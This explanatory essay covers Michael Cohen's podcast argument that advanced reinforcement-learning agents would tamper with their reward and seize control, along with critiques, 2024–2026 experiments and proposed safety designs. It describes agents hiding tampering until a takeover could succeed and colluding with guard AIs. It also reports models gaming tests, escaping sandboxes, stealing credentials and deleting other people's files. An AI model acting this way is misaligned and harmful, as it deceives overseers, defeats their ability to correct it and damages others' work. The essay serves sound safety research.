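# Michael Cohen's Hear This Idea interview on AI agents that tamper with their reward

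## The interview and its argument, step by step

*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* is an episode of Hear This Idea, a podcast about philosophy, the social sciences and effective altruism. The hosts, Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, released it on 25 June 2023, and it runs for about two and a half hours. Their guest, Michael K. Cohen, was then a doctoral student at Oxford, about to join Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Most of the conversation is about a paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne for AI Magazine. Moorhouse warns listeners at the start that they will hear one story about how advanced AI could go wrong, and that there are many other reasons to worry about it. The transcript does not cover regulation; Cohen's proposals on that come from his evidence to Parliament and his later writing.

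*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, argues that a sufficiently capable AI agent that learns its goal from a signal would end up taking control of that signal. Cohen calls this input tampering. An older term, wireheading, comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in whatever an AI system's designers chose to reward. In wireheading, the system interferes with the measurement itself.

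### Learning from reward

Cohen introduces reinforcement learning by contrasting it with supervised learning, in which a program is given inputs paired with correct outputs, called labels, and learns the function that connects them. For example, the input might be a picture and the label "dog" or "not a dog". He counts GPT-3 and its predecessors as supervised learning too, since the input is the text so far and the label is the next word. He says ChatGPT differs because its developers also trained it to earn good ratings.

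A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. It learns how its actions lead to future rewards and picks the actions it predicts will bring the most. The reward is itself an observation, usually a number, which the agent's algorithm treats as evidence of how well the agent is doing. Such an agent often uses supervised learning to predict from past data what will follow each possible action.

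Righetti asked whether a correct label isn't already a kind of reward. Cohen agreed that one could describe supervised learning as reinforcement learning with an extremely short horizon, meaning how far into the future an agent counts rewards. With a longer horizon, an agent can plan, and can give up reward now to learn something useful later. In an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter trace this trade-off to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to a succession of patients to cure the most, given that each prescription also tests the treatment.

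Cohen considers famous game-playing systems slightly misleading examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo started with the rules of Go, so it never had to learn how its moves changed the board, and he would rather call that optimal control. Nobody can give an agent the rules of the real world, so an agent that acts there has to learn how the world responds to its actions, including how the world produces the agent's reward.

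### The magic box

Suppose someone wants to use such an agent to make the world better. Any report on the state of the world might be wrong, so Cohen sets that problem aside by imagining a magic box that is always correct. The box displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent then learns which actions raise the number.

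Moorhouse asked why the designers couldn't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that an agent has actions and observations, and somebody has to specify how a typed sentence enters the program that selects the actions. He had seen no convincing proposal for this, but he didn't call it impossible. Language models now routinely follow typed instructions, but they learned to do so partly through the ratings that Cohen mentions in connection with ChatGPT, so a physical signal still helped shape them.

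The box example also shows why Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming", which he thinks implies that choosing the reward more carefully would fix the problem. In this example the reward is assumed to be perfect, but a physical process still has to deliver it to the agent.

After a period of normal operation, the agent has a long record of actions and rewards, which at least two hypotheses fit. In the distal model, reward equals the number the box displays, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. (Cohen takes the terms from the philosophical problem of distal content.) Other hypotheses fall in between, such as that reward equals the number that travels down a particular wire. As long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both models explain every past reward equally well, and more data of the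 same sort would not distinguish them.

The agent could test the two models with a sheet of paper. If the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The camera picks up the 1, the software passes it along, and the agent records a reward of 1, which shows that the distal model is false.

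We can predict this result because the agent's algorithm counts whatever number arrives as reward. No experiment of this kind could show that reward is the number on the box. Cohen and colleagues explain this in terms of a message and its referent, the thing the message is about. They point out that an agent that receives a large reward may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased its designers, and no observation can refute that. Patching the distal model so that reward equals the number on the box except when paper is in the way would lead to the same behaviour as the proximal model, because both would then make the same predictions about paper.

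The argument does not depend on boxes or digits. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a public summary of the paper, the reward arrives when a camera detects a smiling person, and the test is to glue a photograph of a smile over the lens.

### Six assumptions

Getting from "both models fit" to catastrophe requires six assumptions. Cohen saw this as a merit of the argument, because anyone unsure of the conclusion can identify which assumption they doubt. He thought catastrophe was likely in practice.

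The first assumption is that a very advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would. Cohen pictures an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to spend the early rounds of each game working out what earns points and the later rounds using what it learned. Its designers would not have to program this in. If they randomly altered a policy (the rule by which an agent picks actions) and kept whatever scored best on tasks like these, they would still end up with a policy that works out its goal as it goes. Some researchers doubt that trained systems come to pursue reward at all, which bears directly on this step. If the assumption holds, the agent will think of the proximal model, because people have.

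Cohen next assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and values information properly. It won't test a hypothesis it considers a billion times less likely than the alternative if only the next five rewards count. But it will run an easy test between two comparably plausible hypotheses if it has a long time left to use the answer. Righetti wondered whether this assumption needed stating, since any advanced agent would seem to meet it. Cohen insisted on it because he had designed an agent that violates it, though he had to do so on purpose. He expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.

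The third assumption is that the agent does not start out judging the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen gives chess as an exception. "I am rewarded when I win" is a very simple hypothesis, while the rival hypothesis requires a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a process in that computer that could issue the reward without a win. A chess program has no other use for all that detail, so the rival would start out too improbable to be worth testing. An agent that runs errands in the world needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so representing the proximal model adds almost no complexity.

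Fourth, the agent can experiment without giving up much. A chess program has perhaps twenty moves available at a time, and it is hard to see how any of them could reveal whether people are handing out the rewards. An agent with many possible actions can probably find a test that sacrifices little, particularly if it is clever.

These conditions trade off against one another, and a small calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. The formula and figures are only an illustration and do not come from Cohen. Let p be the probability that the proximal model is right, g the extra reward per step that the agent could collect if it knew this, T the number of steps in its horizon, and c the cost of the test. Testing pays when

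p × g × T > c.

If p = 0.01, g = 0.1 and c = 1, the expected gain over a horizon of 5 steps is 0.005, far below c, so the agent leaves the camera alone. Over 1,000,000 steps the expected gain is 1,000, so the agent runs the test. The break-even horizon is 1,000 steps. At the longer horizon, p would have to fall below one in 100,000 for the test not to be worthwhile. This gives some idea of how strongly the designers would need to bias the agent toward the distal model. Cohen makes the same point without numbers in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he argues that even if the agent finds the intended reading of reward quite a bit more plausible, a long horizon and a test with little downside make tampering worth a try, "just in case".

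The formula treats c as fixed, which favors the argument. If people might catch the agent experimenting and switch it off, the agent risks losing all its future reward, and this loss grows with the horizon just as the gain does. Suppose the agent currently collects 0.9 per step and the test has a probability q of leading to shutdown. The horizon then cancels out of the comparison, and testing is worthwhile only if q is below about one in 900. So a long horizon makes the agent willing to give up a fixed amount of reward for the answer, but it still needs a test that people won't notice or won't mind. Cohen and Hutter include this condition in their article for The Conversation, where they say that a rational agent should test both possibilities if it can do so "without risking much reward".

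Under these four assumptions, the agent runs the test, discards the distal model and tries to maximise the number its camera records. The remaining two assumptions concern what happens to everyone else.

The fifth assumption is that the agent's range of actions is rich enough to make taking over the world possible. If so, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably find a way to do it. Moorhouse suggested that something much more modest might be enough, such as sealing off the room and holding up pieces of paper. "But what if a comet comes?" Cohen replied. If the agent could cut its chance of missing maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would act to do so.

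All this trouble gains the agent very little. If we count one unit of reward per year and treat failure as the loss of all of it, the improvement is worth 0.9 of a unit, less than one year's reward out of a million. But that is more than zero, and the agent's objective includes no penalty for the effort. People feel that spending energy is bad in itself, and Cohen says it is unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent. Each further reduction in risk is therefore worth having, however much energy it takes, as long as the work does not itself endanger the reward. Asteroids and cosmic rays threaten the camera, and people might want to move the paper. Cohen describes the result as a fortress around the provision of reward, meaning the whole physical process that delivers reward to the agent.

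The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker player at any game that can be won. Here the game is over energy. People need some of it to grow food, and the agent can always put more into defence.

Righetti asked whether the danger comes from the confusion about what reward is or from the possibility that somebody might interfere. Cohen thinks both are necessary. If the agent were convinced of the distal model, it would try to raise the number on the box, which by stipulation means making the world better, although it might still seek power to make sure of it. If the reward were instead a person's report of how satisfied they are, an agent that took the distal view would have a reason not to seize control, since the person presumably wouldn't be satisfied with that. An agent that took the proximal view would lack that reason, which is dangerous if it is able to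 seize power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition when it restates the result, saying that self-preservation combined with reward tampering is the optimal strategy "if feasible".

Moorhouse also asked whether a somewhat less advanced agent would do somewhat less harm. Cohen doubted that the argument would hold for such an agent, because people would switch it off if it tampered without having taken over, so it would expect to gain little from trying. But an agent that can reason this way has grounds to leave its reward alone until a takeover could succeed, so its good behaviour before then is weak evidence of what it would do later.

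### Three questions from the hosts

Moorhouse asked why an agent clever enough to deflect comets wouldn't simply set one stored value in its own memory to the maximum, which looks far easier than conquering the world. Cohen mainly replied that the edit would not be enough. People would notice that the agent had stopped doing its job and would shut it down, perhaps the next day, so an agent with a long horizon would also have to secure the computer. He also thinks that an agent already nearly certain of maximal reward would avoid tinkering with its own hardware, in case something went wrong. Righetti compared such tinkering to doing brain surgery on oneself. Moorhouse was unpersuaded, since changing a line of code takes less sophistication than a takeover. He then asked whether the agent could just erase its memory of the low rewards. Cohen said that no model consistent with the agent's past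 data would predict more reward from such forgetting.

Moorhouse seems right that editing the memory is the easier step. Cohen grants that making this edit and then guarding the computer could be optimal behaviour. If so, the agent would be defending a memory cell instead of a camera, and people would be no better off.

Righetti proposed teaching the agent that tampered rewards don't count. The designers could hold paper in front of the camera a few times during training and mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen asked how they would mark them. If they pressed a button that sent a signal to the computer, the distal model would stay the same, and the unwanted proximal model would become "reward equals the number the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button". That model would be slightly more complicated than before, but it would still fit everything the agent had observed.

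Cohen did not dismiss the idea entirely. Enough moves of this kind might make the proximal model so complex that the agent never takes it seriously, as in chess, and he said he would like people to study whether that can work. He was less interested in Moorhouse's suggestion of tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), because his argument already assumes that tampering is so hard that it requires control of the world.

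The hosts also asked why other AI systems wouldn't stop the agent. Cohen answered that systems no more advanced than people would make little difference. Much more advanced systems, if they also plan over the long term toward a goal, satisfy the same first four assumptions, so they too would take over the provision of their reward if they could. The strongest agent can then offer them a deal. If they keep quiet and let it run a helper program, the program will take over the world and give all of them maximal reward forever. Adding guards to watch the guards doesn't help, because the offer appeals to every layer.

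Cohen expects two agents of roughly equal strength to cooperate and leave people out. Most of what protects one agent's reward, such as a system for deflecting comets, also protects the other's, so each loses very little by sharing compared with fighting. Moorhouse then proposed giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen called that unstable, and compared it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court and hoping the balls collide above the basket every time. He thinks that in an early contest each system would probably try to persuade people by text, and that the first to convince them its rival is dangerous would gain a large and lasting advantage.

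This is the least developed of the three replies. A guard that accepts the offer gives up the chance to raise the alarm in exchange for a promise from a much more capable agent. Cohen does not explain why the guard should expect that agent to keep its promise, or how the guard could check what the helper program does. He treats the choice as simply accepting or refusing everything the guard could want. The reply also covers only guards that pursue reward over a long horizon, because a guard that counts only its next few rewards would gain nothing from a promise of reward forever.

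## Do trained systems pursue reward? Objections and evidence

Cohen's argument begins with an agent that works out where its reward comes from and then tries to get more of it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, doubts that training will produce such an agent. He argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), and Moorhouse raised the argument with Cohen in the interview.

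### Reward as something that shapes a policy

Turner starts from how a training algorithm uses reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the algorithm adjust the robot's policy so that the computations that led to this action become more likely in similar situations. Early in training, those computations concern rubbish, bins and arm movements, not the button, so the algorithm has no button-seeking to strengthen. By the time the robot can understand what the button does, its policy already steers toward tidy rooms. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying, so it leaves the button alone.

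In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer explains the same idea with an analogy to dog breeding. Someone tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command, though nobody ever gave a dog a biscuit for sitting. He argues that ordinary reinforcement learning works in a similar way. The program acts for a while, a separate function then scores its actions, and the algorithm uses the scores to change the program's parameters. The program need never observe the score.

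Turner argues that selecting for high reward favours programs that seek anything that goes along with reward just as much as programs that seek reward itself. This is his reply to anyone who argues that such selection must favour reward-seeking programs. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selection favours robots that seek red things as much as robots that seek the goal.

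Turner grants some exceptions. AIXI, an idealised agent that Cohen's co-author Hutter devised, is defined to maximise reward, and Turner agrees that it would seize control of its reward. In September 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without learning a model that predicts the world. Cohen's agent does learn such a model, so the two men are partly discussing different kinds of agent. The scope of Turner's point is also disputed. According to a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms.

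### Cohen's replies

In the interview, Cohen suggested setting aside the word "reward". In his example, an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another needs some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. That observation has a physical source, which the agent can interfere with. Similarly, a chatbot that has learned to work for the words "perfect, that's great" might discover that it can get them by altering what the microphone picks up.

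This is a good answer to Ringer. Even if selection shaped a program's parameters without the program ever observing a score, the program can still read its goals from its inputs. Language-model agents do this whenever they read an instruction or run tests to see whether their code works.

Cohen also asked whether a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. He accepts that it could in narrow tasks like chess, where trying to win is enough. Someone might say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen would say it believes that reward comes from winning. He thinks both describe the same program, but he prefers his own description because it draws attention to the huge inductive bias such a program needs.

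He defended both replies in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize. He urged readers to treat the matter as settled, but commenters did not. One imagined a monk who knows that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation but won't take it, even as an experiment, because it would change what he cares about. Another described a player who studies a game's score closely but has no interest in points won by cheating.

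Cohen conceded that he had worded his first assumption unclearly, and said he had meant it to include deliberately modelling the source of reward. But he maintained that an agent's deeper motives don't matter, just as we don't need to know why Edward Snowden wanted to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried to walk in.

That comparison seems to fail in the situation Cohen's argument is about, where cheating is possible. A player who wants points and a player who wants honest points behave identically only while honest play is the only way to score. The monk example raises a further difficulty. When the agent holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera, it learns what produces reward, but an agent whose goal is already fixed can accept that finding and carry on as before. The experiment redirects only an agent that treats reward as the final authority on what its goal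 is.

Cohen expects varied training to produce agents of that kind. He argues that a policy that has learned to pursue the score in many new games should at least consider the same strategy elsewhere, and would find that it works. This depends on whether training ever offers a chance to tamper. If it doesn't, an agent that would tamper earns the same reward as one that wouldn't, so selection favors neither.

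Turner's view doesn't make the button safe, though. His essay quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Moorhouse asked how Cohen's problem differs from two that researchers discuss more often. In specification gaming, a system meets the literal terms of its task in a way the designers didn't intend. Cohen's example is a boat-racing game in which the program collected bonus items and ignored the race. A better scoring rule would have fixed that but would not help with the magic box.

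Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but leads to different behaviour later. Ringer describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. Ringer finds this unsurprising, because training had selected for "go to the coin" and "go right" equally.

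Cohen attributes this failure to a lack of open-mindedness. The agent's experience fitted two hypotheses, and it became certain of one. A more capable agent would try the more likely one, see whether reward arrived and adjust. He therefore expects this failure to limit how advanced an agent can become, whereas input tampering requires an agent that continues to consider both hypotheses and tests them well. He acknowledges that agents in some of these experiments probably couldn't see any reward after training, so they had no way to correct themselves. For him, this is a reason to think that agents deployed without reward will be of limited use in some settings.

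### The comparison with evolution

Evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well they spread their genes, including through relatives. Yet few people aim at that, and many have never heard of it. Turner uses this example to argue that selecting for something need not produce agents that pursue it.

Cohen replied that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that is still acting on humans. He would expect more people to pursue fitness explicitly after many more generations. He accepts that a training process with weak selection and long gaps between updates could likewise fail to produce a reward maximiser. But he expects future algorithms to discard low-reward policies much faster than evolution discards unfit ones.

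He added that evolution can act only on lives that people actually live. Until recently, wanting sex led to descendants often enough, and sperm banks haven't existed long enough for evolution to adapt us to them. A training algorithm with a learned model of the world can simulate a world with sperm banks and contraception before they exist, check how each policy would do there and refine the policy accordingly.

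In the camera example, this reply fills the gap in Cohen's earlier one. A training algorithm whose model can simulate using the sheet of paper will favour policies that use it, even if no agent has ever tried. The reply applies only if the algorithm has such a model and lets it simulate tampering, and designers have some control over both. It also doesn't cover the model-free methods to which Turner limited his essay.

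In his essay, Cohen tried to dismiss the human example. He pointed out that people have innate drives, such as attraction to others before any romantic experience, so they aren't pure products of reward learning. He accused his critics of assuming that they are. A commenter replied that the critics' theory explicitly includes genetically hard-coded reward circuits, along with learning by prediction. Cohen seems to have misread them on this point.

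### How Cohen arrives at more than 35%

The essay also estimates the chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe, given that human-level AI arrives by 2070. Cohen deliberately chose figures more hopeful than his own views to show that the risk is high even then. For each of the argument's assumptions, he estimated the chance that it fails for at least a certain share of the very advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid the problem.

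| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forms hypotheses at least as well as people | at least 5% | 10% |
| 2. Plans rationally under uncertainty | at least 40%; 80%; 90% | 40%; 10%; 5% |
| 3. Has no large bias toward the distal model | at least 35%; 75%; 90% | 25%; 10%; 3% |
| 4. Can experiment cheaply | at least 30%; 70%; 90% | 30%; 10%; 3% |
| 5. Has actions that make a takeover possible | at least 10% | 15% |
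| 6. Beats weaker players | at least 1% | 5% |

Multiplying these chances together does not give the risk of catastrophe, because a single agent that satisfies all six assumptions is enough to cause one. Failed assumptions protect people only if every agent violates at least one, though different agents could violate different ones. For instance, if the second assumption failed for 90% of agents and the fifth for the remaining 10%, no agent would satisfy all six. Cohen gives a 10% chance that every agent violates at least one assumption.

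He then adds the probabilities of the other ways to survive. Governments might ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban (20%). A smaller group might stop everyone else, using either conventional means and weaker AI (15%) or a very advanced AI that it had built safely (13%). Hardly anyone might ever run such agents carelessly (3%). With the earlier 10%, the total is 61%, which leaves at least 39% for catastrophe. Adding the figures assumes that none of these routes overlap, so 61% is the highest chance of survival they allow.

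The total depends heavily on the reply to Turner. A reader who sees a 30% chance that every agent would violate some assumption, perhaps because trained systems don't pursue reward, would get 81% for survival and a minimum risk of 19%. If that chance is 14% or more, the minimum risk is no longer "more than 35%", the figure in the title. The sum also assigns no probability to all six assumptions holding without catastrophe following, which Cohen treats his paper as having ruled out.

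### What language models have done

Language models now cheat on tasks often enough that people ask Turner whether he was wrong. In a later essay on his website, he argues that what people call reward hacking is nearly always specification gaming, such as when a model writes the expected test answers directly into its code. His 2022 essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake and would take it even without completing the task.

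Turner withdrew one argument, which assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen any interest in it. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He would consider himself wrong if a system trained this way chose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and did so by trying to influence the reward signal itself.

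In an early direct test of tampering, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to nudge Claude gradually toward rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was clearly broken. Turner thinks this supports his view that such systems don't care about tampering. But Cohen would also expect a low count from a model that people could easily switch off, so the result doesn't favour either view.

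A much larger experiment had different results. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew allowed cheating. They wanted to see what might happen to a company that put little effort into preventing reward hacking.

The resulting model, which they called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment containing it), stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no sign of a grader or when misbehaving would earn nothing. The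 researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current episode (one attempt at one task).

This comes close to what Turner predicted would not happen. He could reply that the model may have picked up the idea of a reward-obsessed AI from its training text, an explanation he wants researchers to rule out. He also warns that written reasoning about reward is ambiguous, since a model may use "reward" loosely to mean doing well. Even so, a model that attacks outside computers when a grader will score it, and behaves well otherwise, looks more like an agent pursuing a score than like Turner's tidying robot.

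Released models cheat too, at very different rates. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. That is bad work, but we can infer little from it about whether the agent wants reward.

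The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating did cheat on cybersecurity tests, in which models search for a hidden piece of text within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

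During 2026, AI agents also escaped from test environments to cheat on their assigned tasks, sometimes while trying to avoid detection. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), attributes this to how developers train them. He writes that reward only adjusts the network, but that the system afterwards keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. He describes this as shorthand for behaviour and makes no claim about what the system experiences. The explanation fits the incidents, but it would also fit a system that had merely picked up habits that used to earn reward, so it does not settle the argument with Turner.

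### Does visible cheating count against Cohen?

Current agents cheat openly, even though they can't take over the world. This appears at first to contradict Cohen, who doubted that an agent too weak to take over would risk being switched off for tampering.

But his reasoning was about agents with long horizons. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that an agent counts only the reward from its current task. Honest work earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.3. Cheating works with probability 0.8, but there is a 0.1 chance that someone notices before the grading and blocks the reward. The agent's expected reward is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from cheating and 0.3 from honest work, so it cheats, and it loses nothing if people discover the cheating after the grading.

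Suppose the agent also counts its reward from T later tasks, worth 0.3 each, and that there is a 50% chance that people eventually discover the cheating and shut it down for good. Cheating still gains 0.42 today, but it loses an expected 0.15 for every later task, so it lowers the agent's total expected reward once T reaches 3. An agent that looks even a few tasks ahead therefore has reason to behave. Hacker-Opus showed no interest in reward beyond the episode, which fits an agent that optimises within a single task and so lacks that reason.

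Cohen seems to have been too confident that people would shut down an AI caught cheating. Gray Swan's ranking covers models that companies have released, so a tendency to cheat has not prevented their release. If cheating rarely leads to shutdown, even an agent with a long horizon has less reason to hide minor cheating, so visible cheating does not prove that an agent has a short horizon. A model might also cheat out of habit, without weighing the consequences.

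Most of this evidence also concerns something milder than input tampering. A model that writes the expected answers into its code misleads the checker without altering it. A model that rewrites its reward function has interfered with the provision of reward, as in Denison's experiment and Hacker-Opus. The catastrophe Cohen describes requires an agent that takes lasting control of the whole process and keeps people away from it. An agent that cares only about the current task has no use for that control after the task ends.

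## Designs meant to remove the incentive

Toward the end of the interview, Cohen encouraged researchers to design idealised agents that break at least one of his six assumptions. He considers this the most promising source of new safety ideas. He discussed several such designs, and he and others have since worked further on some of them.

### Short horizons

A myopic agent picks actions to maximise only its next reward or next few rewards. Cohen says this violates the fourth assumption, that the agent loses little by experimenting, because even a brief test uses up much of the time the agent cares about. He finds it hard to imagine an agent that counts only the next hour's rewards taking over the world, though gradually lengthening that horizon makes him nervous.

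Something physical has to signal that the hour is over. If the agent can break the clock and stop the signal, it can go on collecting reward. Designers therefore need to ask how long breaking the clock would take, which may be far less time than conquering the world would. Even with a short horizon, an agent can still do lesser harm, as Hacker-Opus showed.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines myopia with a sealed room. A human operator sits inside with the computer, reads the agent's text on a screen, types replies and enters rewards. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The agent can learn from all its earlier episodes, but it counts only the current episode's rewards, so anything it could cause outside would come too late to increase them.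 This targets the fifth assumption, because the agent has no way to take over the world while its rewards still count.

Cohen agrees that in the older thought experiment of an AI in a box, a very advanced AI could gain power by using the person it talks to outside. Locking the operator in the box with the agent removes that route, but the operator then has to understand anything useful the agent produces before it can reach anyone else. The agent may also flatter or deceive the operator, because it earns reward for convincing answers. Cohen finds this acceptable because people could keep adjusting the system without risking extinction.

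More seriously, the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator recognises the threat and is willing to throw away everything learned in the episode.

The ambiguity about reward also arises here. The computer stores each reward in memory, so "reward is what the operator enters" and "reward is what the memory cell holds" fit the agent's past equally well. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator so that, after leaving, the operator starts a process that alters the cell. To address this, the researchers give the agent an inductive bias against hypotheses that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens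 should need less memory than one that tracks events outside, so the agent should come to prefer it.

Cohen and his coauthors prove that a strong enough bias against models that use more memory probably makes the agent harmless eventually, provided that modelling the outside world takes more memory. Their evidence for this assumption is modest. Among successful programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use grew with the size of the environment. They offer only informal arguments about how the agent behaves before it becomes harmless, and the algorithm is far too slow to run.

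Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," applies myopia to practical training. Training reinforces each action according to its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to fetch a sheet of paper because using it to cover the camera increases reward ten steps later. With MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for fetching the paper unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

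The method is meant to reduce cheating that takes several steps. It does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as an action that fools the overseer, but the researchers consider this kind easier to deal with. The agent's long-term planning is also only as good as the overseer's judgement.

### Pessimism

Another way to discourage experiments is to make the agent judge plans by their worst case. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, from 2020, keeps a set of models that all predict its past observations fairly well. It scores each possible plan by the lowest reward that any of these models predicts, then chooses the plan with the highest score. This breaks the second assumption, that the agent weighs uncertain outcomes in the usual rational way. If the agent has never covered the camera, some plausible model will predict that doing so leads to low reward, so the agent leaves the camera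 alone.

Such an agent might never do anything useful without help. When every option looks bad, it asks a mentor, who could be a person, to act for it. It sees that the mentor's actions turn out fine and becomes willing to take similar ones. Cohen expects it to match the mentor eventually and probably do better, because it can generalise from what it has seen.

Cohen also recommended a related, practical method called RAMBO, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. One neural network learns to act well while another, which models the environment, learns to predict the lowest reward consistent with past data. He thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be safe and superhuman.

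*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler way to produce similar caution. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, for some large L. It then maximises expected reward as usual. A long run of good rewards convinces it that familiar behaviour won't bring the penalty, but doesn't rule out the penalty for new behaviour.

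Suppose L is 1,000 and a familiar plan is worth 0.95 per step. A new plan has a 99% chance of earning 1 per step and a 1% chance of earning −1,000 per step. Its expected value is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01,

so the agent sticks with the familiar plan. If the worst imaginable reward were 0, the new plan would be worth 0.99 and the agent would take it. With the penalty, the agent accepts the new plan only if the chance of disaster is below about one in 20,000. The agent still plans rationally, given its beliefs, so the assumption that fails here is the fourth: holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera now looks extremely expensive.

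When even the best available plan is worth −1 or less, the program hands control to a mentor. With these numbers, that happens when every plan has at least a one-in-500 chance of the penalty. A mentor also takes over at random for short periods, so that the agent learns from good strategies it would never try alone. The chance of starting such a period falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

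Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own planning will never cause an event that a short computer program could recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. So if a short program can recognise a catastrophe and the mentors never cause it, the agent won't cause it either.

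To be large enough, L must be at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each additional bit doubles the required penalty. An L of 1,000, slightly less than 2^10, would cover only events that a program of under ten bits could recognise, which is practically nothing. For a program of 1,000 bits, about as long as a 125-character line of code, L would have to exceed 10^301. But a larger L makes the agent hand over to a mentor in more situations, including harmless ones. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether some setting is both safe and useful.

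They list other limits. No computer can run the exact algorithm, though they hope neural networks could approximate it. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may not be able to reach outcomes its mentors couldn't. The mentors also have to stay safe when they take over in a situation the agent created. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who then took over might not be able to stop it.

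### Imitation

Cohen would prefer that everyone stick with imitation learning rather than use any of these designs. An imitation learner predicts what a human would do in a given situation and does that. It isn't trying to maximise a reward, so it has no reason to seize one.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An AI that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very badly, and a more advanced learner should be better at avoiding such an obvious mistake. The argument covers only takeover and extinction, since people do plenty of lesser harm that a machine could copy.

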